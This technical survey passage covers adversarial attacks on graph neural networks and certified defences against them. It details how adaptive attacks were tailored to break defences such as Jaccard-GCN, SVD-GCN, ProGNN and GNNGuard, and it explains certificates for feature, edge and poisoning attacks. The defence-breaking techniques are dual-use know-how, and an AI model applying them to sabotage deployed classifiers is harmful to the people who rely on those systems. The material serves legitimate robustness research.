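Many defences remove or weaken edges that have a property distinguishing an attacker's edges from genuine ones, such as low word similarity between the nodes they connect. This property is often identified from a single attack. When the defence is tested against that same attack, accuracy stays high because the defence deletes the edges the attack adds. The test does not show whether other harmful edges would get through.

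A defence can also disrupt the attacker's search without making the model robust. GNNGuard gives zero weight to edges that score below its cut-off, so a tiny change to one of them leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient doesn't show which of them could be useful to attack. The attacker can avoid this problem by leaving out the cut-off during the search and restoring it to measure the damage.

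Mujkanovic and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to seven defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published methods into categories and chose mostly one per category, usually the most cited. The table summarises how they adapted their attacks.

| Defence | Main adaptation |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Consider only edges that pass the filter |
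| SVD-GCN | Prefer edges that the low-rank approximation preserves |
| ProGNN | Search on several models trained from different random seeds |
| GRAND | Hold the randomness fixed and start from an attack on ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Ignore the similarity cut-off during the search |
| RGCN | Use its gradients directly, with a small change for numerical stability |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Compute distances to all nodes, so that possible new neighbours also get gradients |

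A first version of the attack that broke Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, while breaking SVD-GCN took about three days. Nettack does badly against SVD-GCN because the approximation removes many of the edges Nettack adds. The gradients are also unreliable because the decomposition is very sensitive to small changes.

The adaptive attack avoids calculating through the decomposition. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the patterns the defence keeps. For a change between nodes $i$ and $j$, the attack estimates the fraction that will survive, using $(P_{ii}+P_{jj})/2$, and multiplies the change by it. In the four-node graph with $r=2$, this fraction is 0.5 for a new edge between $t$ and $m$, but 0.276 for one between $b$ and $m$, which each have a single edge. The attack therefore favours well-connected nodes, and on real networks it mostly added edges to nodes of high degree.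 An ordinary attack on a GCN tends to favour nodes with few edges, because a GCN gives such neighbours more weight.

Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error. At first, the attacker's changes worked only if the defender happened to train with the same random seed. The changes worked in general once the attacker searched for them on several trained models, choosing one at random at each step.

For attacks before training, the study also introduced Meta-PGD, a variant of Metattack that can reverse earlier choices instead of committing to one edge at a time. For single targets, the strongest method was usually a simpler search that tries every possible edge change at the target and its neighbours on the defended model, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. This search adapts to any defence automatically.

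### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer, against attacks made before training and attacks made after it. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges, or about 760 in their version of Cora-ML. For attacks on a single node, the limit was twice the node's number of edges. They targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups that ranged from nodes with one edge to nodes with 15–25.

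Every defence and the baseline GCN were tuned to improve resistance to adaptive attacks without lowering clean accuracy. This makes the comparison fair to the defences and sets them against a stronger baseline than many earlier papers used.

They plotted accuracy against the attack budget and measured the area under the curve, so that a defence wasn't judged at one arbitrary budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because below that accuracy a defender would do better to discard the graph. A score of 0% means no advantage over such a network, and 100% means perfect accuracy.

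The adaptive attacks lowered these robustness scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. An undefended GCN also has some robustness, and almost half of the defences did worse than it under global attacks. Most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported.

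SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% under an attack adapted to the defence that could change 2% of the edges, or about 100. In experiments by Abbahaddou and colleagues, SVD-GCN scored 71.3% on Cora-ML after Metattack had changed 10% of the edges. The data splits and settings differ, but the adapted attack did far more damage with a much smaller budget.

The ranking of the defences also depended on the citation network. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher robustness scores, so the study found no sign that robustness to edge changes reduces accuracy. Part of this correlation comes from how robustness is measured, since every curve starts at the model's clean accuracy.

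Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, whereas adding edges does most of the damage to a plain GCN. A plausible reason is that these defences limit a new neighbour's influence but cannot restore a genuine neighbour that the attacker has removed.

Some of the larger attack budgets may allow enough changes to the graph to alter the correct label, so a model that keeps its original prediction could be over-robust. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with a GCN, which was tested with the same budgets.

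The study considered only changes to edges. Six of the seven defences are not designed to resist changed features. The seventh, SVD-GCN, also simplifies the feature matrix, but in preliminary experiments it was not much more robust than a GCN, even to feature attacks that were not designed to counter it.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Those designed to defeat ProGNN were particularly effective against other models. A model that fails on any of the graphs is not robust in the worst case, and researchers can find this out without designing a new attack. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a particular model damaged it more than any attack transferred from another. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs designed to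 defeat it.

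## Proving how much a nearby change can do

Most of the defences in the previous section lost their advantage under adaptive attacks. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) warn in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* that even a defence that survives every existing attack may fail against a stronger one later. Testing every possible change is infeasible, because there are more than $10^{32}$ ways to flip 12 of the 2,879 word features of a single paper in Cora-ML.

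A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, but does not show that the prediction is correct. If the proof fails, the prediction may still be robust, because most methods check a condition that is sufficient but not necessary.

In the two-layer linear model of the four-node graph, simple arithmetic can prove how much a nearby change can do, because the effects of separate changes add up. If every feature starts at 1 and must stay between −1 and 1, no change to a single node can flip $t$, so $t$ has a certificate for a budget of one node. It has no certificate for a budget of two, because setting $t$ and $b$ to −1 brings the output to −0.371. The features of nodes more than two hops from $t$ do not enter the calculation, however large the graph is.

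### Certifying against changed words

With ReLU, the effects no longer simply add up. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first certificate for this case. They keep only the parts of the matrices that affect the target, which for a two-layer GCN means its two-hop neighbourhood. The attacker may flip at most $q$ features at any one node and $Q$ in total. For the predicted class $y^*$ and a rival class $y$, the worst-case margin is

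$$m(y^*,y)=\min_{\tilde X}\left(f_t(\tilde X)_{y^*}-f_t(\tilde X)_y\right),$$

where $\tilde X$ ranges over all permitted feature matrices and $f_t$ gives the scores at the target. If the margin is positive for every rival class, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

Finding this minimum exactly is usually intractable, so they compute a lower bound:

1. For each hidden unit, find the lowest value $R$ and the highest value $S$ that its input can take before ReLU under any permitted change.
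2. If $R$ and $S$ have the same sign, ReLU either passes the input on or returns zero, and no approximation is necessary. If $R<0<S$, let the output $h$ for an input $z$ be any number that satisfies $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h\le S(z-R)/(S-R)$.
3. Let each feature take any value between 0 and 1.
4. Minimise the margin over everything these rules allow.

The relaxed rules include everything the real network can do, so the new minimum can't be higher than the true one. If the new minimum is positive, the true margin is positive too. All the rules are linear, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Allowing fractional features doesn't change the minimum, because Zügner and Günnemann prove that some best solution uses only zeros and ones.

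Relaxing ReLU can make the bound too low. With $R=-1$ and $S=3$, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 in the real network, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.75. If this unit counts against the predicted class with a weight of 1, the bound may be 0.75 below the true margin.

Solving a linear program for every node would be slow, so Zügner and Günnemann use its dual, a maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. Evaluating the dual once with default values works almost as well as optimising it fully, which raised the largest certifiable $Q$ by only 0.2 to 2.3 flips on average. The dual also provides a candidate set of features to flip. If flipping them changes the real GCN's prediction, the node is provably not robust.

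### How many nodes receive a certificate

Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with 32 hidden units and allowed the attacker 12 flips. They also limited the flips at each node to 1% of the vocabulary, which is 28 words on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and five on Pubmed. The attacker could therefore make all 12 flips at the target itself on Cora-ML and Citeseer, but not on Pubmed.

After ordinary training, 17% of the nodes on Citeseer could be certified as robust, and attacks succeeded on about two thirds. On Cora-ML, 54% could be certified, and attacks succeeded on about a quarter. The remaining nodes were undecided.

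They then used the bound during training. Their loss penalises the model whenever a labelled node's worst-case margin falls below the level corresponding to a 90% probability for the true class. A second version also includes the unlabelled nodes, using their predicted classes and a lower margin corresponding to 60%. The table gives percentages, with accuracy measured on unlabelled nodes.

| Network | Certified: ordinary training | Certified: robust training, labelled nodes | Certified: robust training, all nodes | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: robust, all nodes |
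|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17 | 54 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 74 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| Pubmed | 15 | 62 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

The version with all nodes optimises robustness at the same nodes it later certifies. Those certificates are valid, but the certified share could be lower for papers added later. The version with only labelled nodes is probably a better guide for those papers, and it still more than triples the certified share on Citeseer.

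On Citeseer, 76% of nodes had a certificate, but the model classified only about 71% of all nodes correctly, including the labelled ones. Some certified predictions must therefore be wrong.

Nodes of medium degree tended to be the most robust. Each neighbour has a large influence on a node that has only a few, while having many neighbours gives the attacker more features to change. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes certified as robust to 50 or more flips had neighbourhoods in which at least 80% of the nodes shared one predicted class.

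*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) replaces these bounds with polyhedra, sets of linear inequalities that describe the values the network's units can take. It reports tighter bounds and faster certification. Like the 2019 method, it covers changes to features but not to edges.

### Voting over random graphs

A changed edge is harder to certify because it alters both the weights in $\hat A$ and which features reach the target. Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies the target in each, and predicts the class with the most votes. It therefore doesn't require analysing the network's calculations. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann adapted this method to graphs in 2020.

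Suppose the random copies omit each edge with probability 0.6, and an attacker adds one edge. In 60% of cases the copy omits the new edge, so the clean graph could equally have produced it. The attacker can therefore shift the vote shares by at most 40 percentage points. A class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 55% and still wins, but one with 85% could fall to 45% and lose. The published certificate uses a tighter version of this argument.

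The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original GCN. It has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates the vote shares from a sample. According to Scholten and colleagues, certifying the test nodes of Cora-ML took a million samples and up to 25 minutes. The method also ignores how far a change is from the target, and it can guarantee a prediction against only a few changed words in the entire graph.

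### Intercepting messages

Scholten and colleagues use the graph to get a stronger result. Their smoothing deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks all the features of each node with probability $p_a$. They then assume the worst, that the attacker controls the prediction whenever a single message from an altered node reaches the target. For an altered node $w$ other than the target, the probability that this happens is at most

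$$\Delta_w=(1-p_a)\left[1-\prod_{\text{paths }r}\left(1-(1-p_d)^{|r|}\right)\right],$$

where the product covers the paths from $w$ to the target that visit no node twice and are no longer than the number of layers, and $|r|$ is a path's number of edges. If the altered node is the target itself, the probability is $1-p_a$. The prediction is certain to stay the same if the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than $2\Delta_w$.

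One experiment on Cora-ML used $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$. The formula then gives the following values for nodes with a single path to the target.

| Altered node | Chance that its message arrives | Lead needed for a certificate | Most altered nodes a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.21 | 41 points | 1 |
| One hop away | 0.14 | 28 points | 4 |
| Two hops away | 0.10 | 20 points | 6 |
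| Three or more hops away (two layers) | 0 | None | No limit |

The share of nodes that receive a certificate depends on these figures and on how clear the majority is in the model's votes. Scholten and colleagues found stronger guarantees against attacks from farther away. A smoothed GAT with these settings was 79% accurate, although the smoothing hid the features of about four nodes in five. That model had an extra connection that passed on the target's own features unmasked, so it gave no guarantee against changes to the target.

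In the four-node graph, $m$ has a 0.10 chance of reaching $t$. An edge between $b$ and $m$ would open a second path and raise the chance to 0.15, slightly above a direct neighbour's. Unlike a GCN's weights, these chances do not depend on the degree of the altered node, so $a$ and $b$ are equally dangerous.

The size of the feature change does not affect the guarantee, because the proof already assumes that any message that arrives decides the outcome. An outlier of −4,000 has no more effect on the guarantee than one of −4, so the method avoids the problem that an unbounded input causes for a mean. The same assumption makes the method pessimistic, since most messages that arrive would not change the prediction.

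Estimating the vote shares takes far fewer samples here. On Cora-ML, about 2,000 were enough and took 17 seconds. Removing some edges before smoothing increased the number of certified nodes while accuracy stayed at 80%, but the proof then assumes that the attacker cannot influence which edges the defender removes.

Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee holds only up to a fixed number of altered nodes, because the chance that at least one of their messages arrives eventually reaches one half as more nodes are altered. The method also requires the edges to be known, because an attacker who can add edges freely can create as many new paths as needed.

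### Guaranteeing many predictions together

Certifying nodes one at a time exaggerates what an attacker can do to a whole graph. It assumes the attacker can use the full budget of changes against each node, although all predictions use the same altered graph. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) count how many predictions are guaranteed to stay the same under any one set of changes.

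Suppose ten nodes have receptive fields that do not overlap, and each node's prediction is certified against four changes but not five. If the attacker can make ten changes, no prediction is certified individually. But altering each prediction takes at least five changes, so the attacker can alter at most two, leaving at least eight unchanged.

In a real graph the receptive fields overlap, and one change may count against several nodes. Let $b_u$ be the number of words the attacker adds at node $u$, $p_n$ the smallest number of changes for which node $n$ has no certificate, and $R(n)$ its receptive field. The largest number of predictions that might change is the solution of

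$$\max_{b,z}\sum_n z_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{u\in R(n)}b_u\ge p_nz_n,\qquad\sum_u b_u\le\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the total budget and $z_n$ is 1 if the certificate for node $n$ no longer applies and 0 otherwise. Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractional values to solve this quickly. That gives the attacker more options than in reality, so the guarantee remains valid.

On Citeseer, with randomised smoothing as the underlying certificate, the average certifiable number of word deletions rose from 7.18 to 351.73. With Zügner and Günnemann's certificate, the average for word additions rose from 17.12 to 971.36. These averages weight each budget by the share of nodes guaranteed at that budget, so a small share of nodes still guaranteed at very large budgets can raise them a lot. In a test on Cora-ML that included both word and edge deletions, the guarantee covered at least half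 of the nodes for up to 39 word deletions, compared with six when nodes were certified separately.

A collective certificate gives the number of predictions that will stay the same under attack, but doesn't identify them. An attacker targeting one paper can still use the entire budget on it, so the certificate is useful against global attacks but adds nothing for a single target.

The method also depends on nodes having limited receptive fields. If the attacker can add edges, any node can become a neighbour of any other, so every receptive field may include the whole graph and the advantage disappears. Schuchardt and colleagues still get large gains for changed features and deleted edges, and cite earlier work that considers added edges less relevant in practice. The gap is still serious, because added edges cause most of the damage to an ordinary GCN in the attack experiments.

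### Certificates against changes before training

All these certificates assume that the trained weights stay fixed. If the attacker alters the graph before training, a proof must cover every model that training could produce from any permitted graph.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, solve this for changed features by considering very wide networks. As the layers get wider, the trained network's output approaches that of a support vector machine, a classifier whose training has a known mathematical solution. For two classes, its score for the target is

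$$\sum_i y_i\alpha_iQ_{ti},$$

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that training sets. The number $Q_{ti}$, from the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the outputs for $t$ and $i$ respond to small changes in the network's weights. The graph and the features affect the score only through these numbers.

The proof replaces the training process with the equations its solution must satisfy, and bounds how much the attacker can change each entry of $Q$. A solver then searches for the lowest score in favour of the original class. If that score is positive, no permitted change before training can alter the prediction. The method also covers backdoor attacks, which change features both before training and at the test node.

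The equivalence is exact only for infinitely wide layers. If the narrowest layer has width $h$, the difference shrinks in proportion to $\ln h/\sqrt h$, with high probability. That expression is 0.69 for the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used and still 0.09 for 10,000, so the guarantee does not apply to a GCN the size of theirs. The optimisation also needs two yes-or-no variables for each labelled node, or 280 for Kipf and Welling's 140 labelled papers on Cora. It can become very slow as the number of labelled nodes grows, so it is best suited to graphs with few labels.

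*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kernel to certify against attackers who change training labels but not features. Its certificates are exact, so a node without one can be attacked successfully, but they also require sufficiently wide networks. In their overview of earlier work, Gosch and colleagues list only one other training-time certificate for node classification, a smoothing method against injected nodes. None of the three certificates covers an attack such as Metattack.

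### Bounds on average error

Other theoretical results concern a model's average behaviour. For example, the vulnerability bound from Abbahaddou and colleagues limits a probability over graphs drawn from a distribution.

Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, ask whether robustness on the training data extends to new data. They study models that assign one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. Their bound has the form

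$$\text{robust error on new graphs}\le\text{robust margin error on training graphs}+\text{complexity term}.$$

The left side is the probability that an attacker can make the model misclassify a new graph. The margin error is the share of training graphs on which, after the worst attack, the true class does not lead by at least a chosen amount. The complexity term depends on the trained weights and shrinks as the number of training graphs grows. PAC-Bayesian analysis derives this term by adding random noise to the weights and limiting how much the output changes. Liang and colleagues adapt the noise to the directions in which the output is most sensitive, so the main size factor in their bound is the number of classes instead of the width of the hidden layers.

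A bound of 10% would mean that attacks succeed on at most one new graph in ten on average, but it would not identify which graphs are safe. Using the bound also requires finding the worst attack on every training graph, or having a certificate that rules one out, so it does not replace the methods for individual predictions. The bound assumes that the graphs are drawn independently from one distribution, so it does not apply directly to papers in a single citation network, where the edges make predictions depend on one another.
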